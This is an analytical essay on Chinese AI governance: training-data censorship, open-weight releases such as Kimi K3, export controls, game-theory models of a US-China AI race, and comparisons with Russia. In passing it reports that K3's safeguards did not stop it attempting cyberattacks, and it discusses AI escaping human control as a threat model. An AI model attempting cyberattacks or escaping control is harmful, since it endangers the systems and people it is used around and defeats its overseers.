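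It is much harder to say whether the rules make Chinese models less capable in general. Throwing out a whole source because 6 percent of it is forbidden must lose some useful text, and companies have complained. In April 2024, an article by Alibaba asked regulators to relax the rules on training data and control what models say instead. But Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who said that companies could use forbidden data and hide it from the regulator. CSET (2025) also doubts how closely companies will follow the standards while rushing to release new models.

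Any harm the rules do to performance has been small enough for Chinese models to do well in international rankings, including for coding. The Wall Street Journal reports that they are safer than American models by some measures, with less violence and pornography, but that keeping up could become harder as AI grows more sophisticated. ChinaTalk's 2024 assessment, *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, likewise found that censorship limited what the leading models would say without ruining their answers to other questions. Nobody has measured how good the same models would be without the rules.

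### Kimi K3 and who would notice a dangerous model

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's conference speech. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the model ranked first on a leaderboard for designing the visible parts of websites. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who now works for OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let companies publish the weights of such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

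The US and British governments later examined several of the top Chinese models, including K3. They rated the models significantly worse at hacking than the best American ones, but K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press concludes that Chinese models already pose a real risk of misuse, but evidently not a large enough one for Beijing to block their release.

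Beijing gets a lot in return for accepting that risk. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights partly make up for this, because developers worldwide improve the models for free. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a model once they have its weights. The army, banks and ministries can run it offline on secret data, without depending on a foreign company that could cut them off. This gives the Chinese state more control over the AI it uses, though it can't control copies elsewhere.

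An engineer at Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them at a dangerous scale. Organised criminals might still be able to. In *Kimi and Xi*, an episode of the Chinese technology podcast ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria estimates that running K3 takes about a dozen specialised chips and a couple of million dollars.

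It is disputed whether Chinese regulators would have noticed if K3 had been much more dangerous. Trivium China (2026) wrote that month that regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or decide who could use it. They can refuse to register a public chatbot, but that doesn't stop a developer from publishing weights on a foreign website. Zakaria doesn't think regulators test for hacking or biological capabilities. If so, they would know that a model was dangerous only if its developer told them and they believed it.

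Irene Zhang, a colleague of Zakaria's, thinks this relies too much on what is written down. The internet regulator is probably in close contact with the laboratories, and Zhang suspects officials have some idea of what a model can do before its release. Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, goes further and argues that Beijing would need to add very little to its existing rules. A ChinaTalk discussion with Matt Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu also made the point that China, unlike the United States, already has a registration process it could extend to cyber risks.

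Officials can stop a release informally, since few founders would ignore a call from the regulator. But someone first has to find out what the model can do. Lily Ottinger, who has visited several Chinese labs, got the impression that they make their models exactly as safe as the law requires, because they are short of computing power. If the law doesn't require a test for hacking ability, labs may not run one, even if they have a good relationship with the regulator.

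### ChinaTalk's three scenarios

In July 2026 the ChinaTalk team tried to predict what Beijing would do when a Chinese laboratory matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that Chen later named in his article. Anthropic had kept its preview version from general release and let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, an arrangement called Project Glasswing. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines a future Z.ai model, GLM 6, with similar abilities and describes three possible outcomes:

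- *Let it rip.* Z.ai publishes the weights as usual. Beijing puts up with some cyberattacks, and then checks later models more closely before they come out.
- *A Chinese Glasswing.* Ministries and important state companies get the model first and use it to repair their systems, while the intelligence services look for ways into foreign ones. Trusted private companies come next, and the public eventually gets a weakened version.
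- *The black box.* The state keeps the full model for itself, and Z.ai sells a weakened version to everyone else.

The four authors gave very different odds:

| Author | Let it rip | Chinese Glasswing | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan Schneider | 20% | 65% | 15% |
| Aqib Zakaria | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Lily Ottinger | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Irene Zhang | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Average | 32.5% | 45% | 22.5% |

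Zakaria took the first scenario seriously because K3 and an earlier Z.ai model had both recently come out without any visible scrutiny, and officials at the Shanghai conference had praised openness. A Chinese model comparable to Mythos would also be excellent publicity if it caused no disaster.

Schneider answers that the benefits of open weights are spread thinly, while the drawbacks fall on security services that don't want to share hacking tools. The laboratories also need to earn money, which is hard when anyone can download the product. But Schneider doubts that Xi would take over a laboratory completely, because Xi learned from the government's earlier crackdown on technology companies that he can't rely on the state to make breakthroughs itself.

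Ottinger expects parts of the government to push to give Chinese developers the best tools available. But once officials have to approve a release, they may keep testing for months because none of them wants to be blamed for what happens next.

Zhang bases the case for the black box on history. China kept its nuclear and satellite programmes secret for years, and during the Cold War it built whole industrial towns in remote areas to hide them from American and Soviet spies. A model is easier to hide than a factory, especially when outsiders can't confidently estimate China's computing power. The main difficulty is staff, since China has few star researchers and many of them have worked abroad. Zakaria objects that the government would first have to realise how good the model was and then reverse its public support for openness.

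These odds are informed guesses by four people who know one another's arguments, so the average deserves little weight. It matters more that Z.ai finishes the model in every ChinaTalk scenario. Beijing never orders the company to stop training because the model might become too powerful to control. In the black box scenario, officials even press other laboratories to give up computing power so that Z.ai can have more.

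### New limits in the autumn of 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed new export rules for 23 AI technologies. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), companies could not export AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model if it met any of three conditions:

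- training it took at least 10^26 calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that no released Chinese model had reached the draft's first threshold. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded 2 trillion parameters, and the next models from several other companies probably would too.

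These thresholds measure how capable a model is, or at least how large, but they don't limit what a company can train in China. A company needs permission only to send the core technology abroad, and foreign customers can still use a restricted model over the internet. ChinaTalk puts the rules for frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property.

The rules may not restrict open weights much either. They exempt technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly. The ministry promised automatic licences for new open releases. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, said companies could basically go ahead once they had filed the paperwork. Companies already have to register such exports while the draft is under discussion. By 25 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone ahead with open releases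 and overseas licensing (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Through registration, the government at least learns what is leaving the country, which it might not have known when Moonshot published K3.

The ministry's stated aims included keeping AI under human control, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports, but the dangers the ministry described came from people. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" might obtain technology for attacking sensitive systems. Chen had described the same kinds of enemy a month earlier.

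Chinese companies then became more careful about their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai had already carried out security reviews in August, before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and had warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

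This is the closest that Chinese companies have come to restraining capability. They weakened only one dangerous skill in the versions they released and kept improving the models in other ways. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, calls it a good compromise but says that no method can remove the risk completely. The companies may also have stronger, unreleased versions.

The result partly resembles ChinaTalk's second scenario, except that companies have done most of the weakening and no programme is known to give ministries first access. The real test may come when China has a model in the Mythos class, which IAPS, an American think tank cited by ChinaTalk, forecast for around February 2027.

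Stricter rules could be ready by then. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, to divide models into three tiers. Companies could publish ordinary models after filing paperwork and frontier models after a security assessment, but in principle they couldn't publish models that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Both proposals would limit who can get a model after a laboratory has built it.

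### The Party's hold on the laboratories

If the leaders wanted to stop a project, they could probably do so quickly. Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models. At those meetings, officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. Executives also remember what happened to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and to the ride-hailing company DiDi during the earlier crackdown.

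Moving abroad gives Chinese AI companies limited protection from the Chinese authorities. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. After the authorities reviewed the sale, the two companies had to reverse it. Under the October draft, a deal like this would need an export licence.

The state also owns part of some laboratories, though the Party can give a company orders without owning shares in it. DeepSeek recently raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors that included Tencent and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in 20 billion yuan of that himself, apparently to keep control, and had reportedly turned down Alibaba for the same reason. Zhang takes this as a sign that DeepSeek hasn't fully accepted the role of national champion.

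So far officials have used this power mainly to keep Chinese technology under Chinese control. They can stop a founder from selling a company with a phone call, and they could stop a training run the same way, but there is no public record of anyone in the leadership doing so.

### Whether fear has slowed a Chinese project

No Chinese lab is publicly known to have slowed or abandoned a frontier model because the lab or the government feared how powerful it would become. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after releasing the model. Ottinger wondered at the time whether the delay meant that labs were thinking more about safety, but Moonshot had already announced a publication date and published the weights before then. In September Alibaba said it planned to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, several times as many as K3.

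The known delays to Chinese model releases have American causes. Z.ai meant to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, according to Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). One reason is that American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. New American limits on renting computing power could push the release into 2027 and delay Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, until the middle of that year.

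Beijing might have stopped a project in secret. If Zhang is right that a frontier model is easy to hide, a cancelled one would be even easier. But reporters found out about the Commerce Ministry's private meetings and Z.ai's missed deadline, so they would probably have heard if the government had ordered a leading laboratory to halt its flagship model.

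## Why a government that fears AI may still race

China's leaders could believe that advanced AI endangers the Party and still decide to build it, because falling behind the United States might endanger the Party too. Rulers faced a similar choice over railways and factories. Some blocked the new technology, but most of those rulers later changed their minds when a foreign power threatened them.

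### When rulers block a technology

In the early nineteenth century the Austrian emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that a ruler may reject a technology that would make the country richer and increase tax revenue because it can also make the ruler easier to remove.

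New technology may threaten a ruler's hold on power in several ways. It may enrich the ruler's rivals, as industry enriched factory owners who then wanted a say in government. It may also make threats harder to predict. A ruler who knows which regions are rebellious can station the army there, but after a big economic change trouble could start anywhere, so the army has to spread out. Finally, rulers who have survived for years are probably well suited to existing conditions and may not suit new ones.

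In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a free technology that multiplies the country's output by α > 1. The ruler lives on taxes and gets nothing after losing power. The citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler with a challenger, who always adopts the technology. The cost of replacing the ruler depends partly on luck, but averages μ if the ruler has adopted the technology and γμ if the ruler has blocked it, where γ is at least 1. A higher μ means the ruler is more entrenched, and a higher γ means that adopting the technology makes the ruler relatively easier to replace.

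Citizens remove a ruler who has adopted the technology only if the replacement costs less than nothing, which can happen when the ruler is incompetent. They remove a ruler who has blocked it if the cost is below α − 1, the extra output they would get from the challenger. Given the range of luck that Acemoglu and Robinson assume, the ruler's chance of staying in power is

after adopting: 1/2 + μ

after blocking: 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

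with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Adopting also multiplies the ruler's tax revenue by α, so the ruler adopts when

α × (1/2 + μ) ≥ 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

Suppose the technology raises output by 5 percent (α = 1.05) and γ is 1.4. These values are invented, but they show how three rulers could respond differently to the same technology:

| Ruler | μ | Chance of staying after adopting | Chance of staying after blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking |
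|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 50% | 45% | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Fairly entrenched | 0.3 | 80% | 87% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Very entrenched | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Acemoglu and Robinson find that only fairly entrenched rulers block a new technology. Weak rulers have to please citizens or be thrown out, and very entrenched rulers can take the extra revenue without risk. Rulers are also more likely to block a technology when losing office would cost them more, such as income from feudal estates.

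It is unclear which of these rulers the Chinese Communist Party resembles. It looks very entrenched after more than 75 years in power, but it spends more on keeping public order than on its army and doesn't seem to think it is safe. By Kuran's reasoning, it couldn't be sure of its safety even if the country were calm. If its leaders see themselves as the ruler in the middle row, they have a reason to block a technology that threatens them.

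Acemoglu and Robinson then add a foreign power that may invade, and is more likely to succeed against a country with worse technology. Suppose the ruler in the middle row would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding invasion after blocking the technology and an 84 percent chance after adopting it. Blocking is now worth 0.87 × 0.80, or 0.696, and adopting is worth 1.05 × 0.80 × 0.84, or about 0.706, so the ruler adopts. The four-point advantage against the invader changes the decision, even though the citizens are as dangerous as before.

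### Railways, factories and foreign fleets

Russia is the clearest case of a regime that held a technology back. Under Tsar Nicholas I (1825–1855), the country built only one railway line. His government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities, that railways would let them travel, and that education would create opponents of the monarchy. By 1860, Russia had about an eighth of Britain's industrial output per person.

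Russia then lost the Crimean War. The next tsar, Alexander II, decided that backward technology had left the country exposed, and he built railways, freed the serfs and brought in a Western legal system. The old fears turned out to be reasonable, because industry created an urban working class and the political tensions that followed led to the revolution of 1905.

Japan's rulers had banned almost all foreign trade before an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Within about fifteen years, a new government was industrialising as fast as it could. It tried to keep industry from threatening its rule by leaving much of it to a few wealthy families close to the government and choosing a constitution that kept power with a small elite. China's leaders have a similar arrangement with their AI companies, which can grow very large but can't ignore demands from government ministries.

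In Britain and Germany, by contrast, the landowners who dominated politics mostly let industry grow. Acemoglu and Robinson think they could do so safely because institutions such as the House of Lords protected their position. The German landowners had opposed factories in the east of the country, but changed their attitude in the 1850s after forming an alliance with industrialists.

Acemoglu and Robinson describe these interpretations as speculative. They have no independent measure of how secure each elite felt, and it is easy to assume afterwards that those who accepted railways felt secure. There is stronger evidence that Russian and Austrian rulers blocked railways out of political fear, because historians have documented their reasons.

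These cases support part of the hopeful argument about China, since they show that rulers sometimes give up a powerful technology to protect themselves. But Nicholas I could do so for thirty years because he didn't expect it to lose him a war. China's leaders are unlikely to make that mistake, because the Party's account of modern history begins with Britain's victory over China in the Opium War, a defeat that also alarmed Japan's rulers.

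### What the Party did with the internet

The Party could have blocked the internet as a dangerous technology, but it didn't. Kendra Schaefer told CNBC that predictions of Chinese self-restraint over the internet all proved false. That fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory if the Party found a way to make the internet less threatening, which it did by blocking foreign websites and making Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted. In the model's terms, censorship lowered γ. Nicholas I had no comparable way to keep revolutionaries from using railways built to carry grain.

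In their history of Chinese AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan note that censorship helped Chinese technology companies grow by shielding them from their main Western competitors. They also suggest that chatbots may worry the Party less than social media does, because a chatbot's mistake about Tiananmen Square reaches one user while a viral post reaches millions.

The Party is therefore likely to treat AI as it treated the internet, and its rules on chatbots suggest that it already does. The internet example is less useful for predicting what leaders would do if they came to expect an AI takeover, because the internet itself never resisted control.

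Governments also have a reason to show more restraint over superintelligence than over railways or the internet. A country without railways gives up much of its economic growth, but one that stops short of superintelligence could still use less capable AI in its factories, hospitals and offices. Blocking a technology is more attractive when it sacrifices less growth, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model also implies.

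### A game between two governments

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the foreign power's technology doesn't depend on what the ruler does. But the United States and China watch each other, and each might slow down if it expected the other to. A simple game with invented numbers shows how much their choices depend on that expectation.

Suppose that each government cares only about its own survival, which for the United States means the survival of elected government. Its chance of surviving is

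survival = (1 − risk from within) × (1 − risk from abroad)

The risk from within includes uprisings, coups and the escape of the country's own AI. It is 10 percent if the government races to build advanced AI and 2 percent if it holds back. The risk from abroad is 5 percent if both governments race or both hold back. A government that holds back alone faces a 20 percent risk from abroad, and one that races alone faces a 1 percent risk. China's chances of survival are then:

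| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds back** | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0.98 × 0.80 = 0.784 |
| **China races** | 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

China does better by matching what the United States does, whether that is racing or holding back. The same is true for the United States, because the payoffs are the same for both. This is an *assurance game*, in which each side prefers joint restraint to winning alone, but holds back only if it expects the other to.

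To find out how confident China has to be, let *p* be the chance that the United States holds back. China should hold back when

0.931p + 0.784(1 − p) > 0.891p + 0.855(1 − p)

Compared with racing, holding back gains China 0.040 if the United States also holds back and loses it 0.071 if the United States races. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if *p*, the probability that the United States holds back, is above 0.071 ÷ (0.040 + 0.071), or about 64 percent. In this example, China's leaders should race unless they think American restraint is fairly likely, even though racing makes the Party five times as likely to fall from within.

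They have little reason to think so. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In December, Qian described asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian concluded from American policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". A Chinese leader who heard this would put *p* well below 64 percent.

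Confidence wouldn't help if winning were attractive enough. Suppose a government that races alone also gains world dominance, and values it as much as an extra 0.05 chance of survival. Racing alone is now worth 0.941, more than the 0.931 from joint restraint. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. In this example, any value above 0.04 for dominance creates one, so a small ambition could lead even a government that greatly fears AI to race.

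How much China's leaders fear AI also matters. Without the bonus for dominance, China should race whatever the United States does if racing carries less than about a 6 percent risk from within, and hold back whatever the United States does if the risk is above about 17.5 percent. American behaviour affects the decision only between those two figures. Tegmark's claim that China would have a reason not to build AGI even if the United States didn't exist fits this example, because a China with no rival would hold back to avoid the extra risk at home. With the United States as a rival, China's leaders would hold back only if they thought racing was very dangerous.

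China's leaders would also hold back, whatever the United States did, if they thought that holding back alone carried a risk from abroad of less than about 13 percent, instead of 20 percent. Chen Yixin's article suggests that they do worry about falling behind, although they could reasonably think that China's nuclear weapons would keep an American lead in AI from bringing the Party down. Five of the six dangers he listed came from adversaries, including better-armed foreign militaries and American efforts to stop China catching up.

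An American AI that escaped human control would be another danger from abroad, but it has little effect on China's choice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that such an AI topples the Party whenever the United States races. The Party's chance of survival then falls to about 0.745 if China holds back alone and 0.812 if both countries race. Racing is still the better response, and the confidence China needs in order to hold back barely changes, from 64 to 63 percent. The danger gives China a strong reason to want the United States to stop but almost no reason to stop first, because holding back doesn't protect the Party from an American AI.

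The two governments may also disagree about the risks, so fear on the Chinese side alone isn't enough to produce joint restraint. If American leaders thought racing carried only a 3 percent risk from within, they would race whatever China did. Chinese leaders who knew this would race too, unless they put their own risk from racing above about 17.5 percent.

The example may also exaggerate how deliberately China is racing. Kyle Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, they are already holding back in one sense, but the reason is that they have other priorities. They might change course quickly if they came to believe that the Americans were about to develop AGI.

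### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They were responding to proposals for an American programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, such as the one for AGI that a commission advising Congress on China recommended in 2024.

Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who support a race, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the winner.

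The first danger of a race is war. A superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw this coming would have a reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Good security would give the rival more reason to attack, because it could no longer keep up by stealing the research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

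Loss of control would also be more likely. AI could give a country a decisive lead only if it improved very quickly, because slower progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement would leave engineers little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, whoever gave it orders would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy. In China, it could free one leader from the rest of the Party.

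The danger of war makes racing alone less attractive in the numerical example. Suppose the possibility of an attack by the other side raises the risk from abroad of racing alone from 1 percent to 10 percent. Racing alone is then worth only 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81. China should now hold back if it thinks there is at least a 37 percent chance that the United States will hold back too. A 0.05 bonus for dominance also no longer turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

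Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic still. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two payoffs, but their text makes sense only with the payoffs as given here.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is this low because they treat joint restraint as ten times as good as a race. If they are right, governments wouldn't need a perfect way to check on each other.

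They also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would accept the 10 percent risk unless something brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

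The argument is a good answer to the claim that the United States must race because superintelligence would be all-powerful, but it is less convincing as a prediction of what governments will do. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments want to survive and don't place much value on dominance, but Dario Amodei, whom they quote, wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They also assume that each government recognises the dangers, but a government that trusts its own engineers will put the risk of losing control much lower than they would.

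If AI gave only a gradual military advantage, which they say is possible, the case for a desperate race would be weaker, but so would the argument that a race leads to war. China and the United States might then compete in AI for decades, as they do in other technologies, without either government thinking its survival was at stake.

### Whether the country that is behind will hold back

The numerical example leaves out China's lag behind the United States. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) includes it in a similar model of two countries deciding whether to race or pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so they have an interest in showing that a pause can work. The model assumes that a country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would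 harm both countries.

The result depends mainly on how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefits of winning. If it would be bad enough, both countries pause without needing to trust each other. If governments care more about losing to their rival, both race. Between these extremes, the countries may play an assurance game, in which each is willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same. In another part of this range, the leading country pauses and the one behind keeps going, hoping to overtake it. This is close to what Amodei fears China would do if American companies slowed down by more than their lead.

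Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two countries are nearly level, because a small sacrifice of safety could then decide who wins. A pause becomes easier if winning brings less of an advantage. It also becomes easier if neither country is sure that superintelligence is possible, because each then has less reason to take big risks to build it. By that reasoning, Chinese doubts about AGI could make a pause easier, even though they also make China less afraid of AGI.

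### Three views of when Beijing becomes cautious

China specialists disagree about how the country's position affects its caution about AI. Singer and Sheehan think the Party tightens control over AI when it feels strong. Xiaomeng Lu thinks leaders talk more about safety as Chinese models approach the frontier, while Kyle Chan thinks Beijing becomes more willing to discuss an agreement as China falls behind.

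These views are hard to test partly because observers disagree about how far China is behind. Within days of each other in September 2026, Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China appeared to be falling behind, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the leading Chinese model only 3 percent behind the leading American one on LiveBench, a set of tests, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. A month later, the index reported by Tom's Hardware showed a gap of 18 points, so leaders in both countries can find figures that support what they already believe.

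Singer and Sheehan's view fits the early 2020s best. China's economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, and its companies dominated facial recognition. The government fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and started to regulate algorithms. Then ChatGPT showed how far behind China was in language models, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. The regulator's draft rules from that April would have required generative AI to be truthful and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and scholars objected, the regulator issued a much softer final version in July.

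The pattern has been less clear since DeepSeek's success in January 2025. Some of the company's staff reportedly had to give up their passports, and provincial officials began screening its potential investors, which fits the idea that Beijing tightens control when China is strong. But the economy was still weak, and local governments were rushing to use DeepSeek's models. In July 2026, when Kimi K3 ranked third in the world, Beijing let Moonshot publish the model's weights. The government proposed its strict export rules in October, after Chinese models had slipped down the rankings. Singer and Sheehan would have expected stricter control in July than in October.

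The theory also concerns control over companies, content and staff, and some of that control can help China compete. For example, taking away an engineer's passport keeps the engineer's knowledge in China, where it can be used to build a better model.

Lu's view fits the summer of 2026 well. A study by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That July, Xi gave his most prominent speech on AI safety. Lu told DigiChina that Xi had also said more than usual about the subject at a national science conference a few days earlier.

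But Chinese leaders were already talking about AI safety when China was further behind the frontier. In October 2023 China published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the next month it sent representatives to Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Party's Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Being near the frontier therefore doesn't explain why the government took up the subject, though it may explain why Xi himself did.

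The agreements of September 2026 support Chan's argument. Chinese models had lost ground, and Beijing agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and to a dialogue in November. But China was also behind in May 2024, when the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, China sent a delegation led by Foreign Ministry officials, without the technical experts who might have discussed safety in detail, and the talks made no meaningful progress. In the spring of 2026, Xi agreed to new talks even though the gap was narrowing.

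Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, doubts that weakness makes Beijing more willing to negotiate. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Party surely wouldn't want an uncontrollable AI to undermine its rule. But he said it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing wants an international solution, particularly when it thinks it is at a disadvantage. A trailing country might see any limit as a way to keep it behind. The Geneva talks fit Remler's view better than Chan's.

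Four years and a handful of events are too little evidence to settle which of these views is right. The views could all be partly true, since rules for companies, speeches about safety and willingness to negotiate are different things. None of the views predicts that China will limit how capable its models become.

If Chan is right, Beijing may become more willing to talk about limits as the American lead grows, but Washington sees less reason to accept them. Trump explained why he didn't want to share AI with China by saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, gave a safety argument for staying ahead, saying, "You cannot do safety from second place."

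## How Russia, the Gulf monarchies and Vietnam compare

If fear of losing power makes rulers careful about AI, we should see similar caution in other authoritarian countries. Russia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Vietnam make a useful comparison because they differ in wealth, ideology and relations with the United States. For each, we can ask what danger its leaders name, how they respond, and whether they limit AI's capabilities. The last question is a weak test because none of the four has a laboratory near the frontier, so not building a frontier model isn't evidence of restraint.

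### Putin's fear of foreign values

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Since then he has talked more about how foreign AI might influence Russians, usually at AI Journey, a yearly conference run by the state-controlled bank Sberbank. In 2023 he complained there that many Western systems reflect an ethics Russia objects to, and that an algorithm trained only on English data might treat Russian culture as if it didn't exist, Euronews reported.

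By November 2025 Putin was describing language models as a means of mass influence. He said in a speech that they could shape "the semantic space of entire countries" (TASS, *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies*). He also called for a national task force to coordinate work on Russian models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*).

Putin went further in his speech of 26 November 2026. TASS's *President Putin’s key statements at AI Journey conference* quotes him as saying that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of people, "shaping their consciousness and value code". He wants Russian researchers to digitise archives and other reliable material for training, to protect "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values".

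According to The Insider, an independent Russian news site, Putin also cited research on "subliminal learning", in which one model passes its traits and preferences to another of similar design through training data. If foreign values can spread this way, a Russian company that trains its chatbot on a foreign model's answers may import them without noticing.

By Kuran's reasoning, this would threaten Putin's rule slowly and be hard for the police to detect, because it would change people's private views without bringing them together.

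Putin's other main fear is that a foreign supplier could shut down software Russia depends on. He said Russia must not repeat a situation in which someone presses a "button" and everything stops working, or in which foreigners secretly use the software for their own ends. Russian businesses had already had trouble when foreign partners left. A year earlier, he had said that government, security and law enforcement should rely only on Russian technology, according to TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* (2025).

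He came closest to discussing loss of control when he spoke about AI agents. He wants officials to define which steps an agent may not take without human control, and he warned that AI with unrestricted access to data and systems could multiply people's mistakes and malicious intent. But he also called AI an instrument "in human hands". His example was "black October", the surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks that people launched in October 2026.

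Putin seems less worried about unemployment than many other leaders. He expects AI agents to replace mid-level staff as well as junior ones, and says AI could help Russia overcome its shortage of workers. Job losses could still cause unrest in particular cities or professions, but a government facing a labor shortage has less reason to slow AI down to protect jobs.

He has consistently opposed bans on AI. In 2023 he said that if Russia banned it, others would develop it and Russia would fall behind. He added that countries would want to negotiate as soon as they felt threatened by AI's uncontrolled spread. This is nearly the same as the hopeful argument about China, except that he expected the fear to come later. TASS's list of his key statements in 2026, after the cyberattacks, includes calls for better protection and more Russian AI but no proposal for negotiations.

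### Russia's law on large models

In March 2026 the Russian government proposed limiting the use of foreign chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, saying it wanted to protect the country's traditional values. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values” are Part of the Same Security* (2026) connects the proposal to Russian military writing, which has treated values and collective identity as a main battlefield since at least 2014. If this connection is right, the government sees foreign chatbots partly as weapons.

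The government then softened its plans. Large companies objected to the first draft, and a presidential council on civil law complained that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code. The version parliament adopted in July no longer banned cross-border AI services, according to Denuo (2026), a law firm. It also dropped a category of "trusted" models, which would have faced the strictest requirements. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reports that the clause on traditional values remained, though it too had drawn questions.

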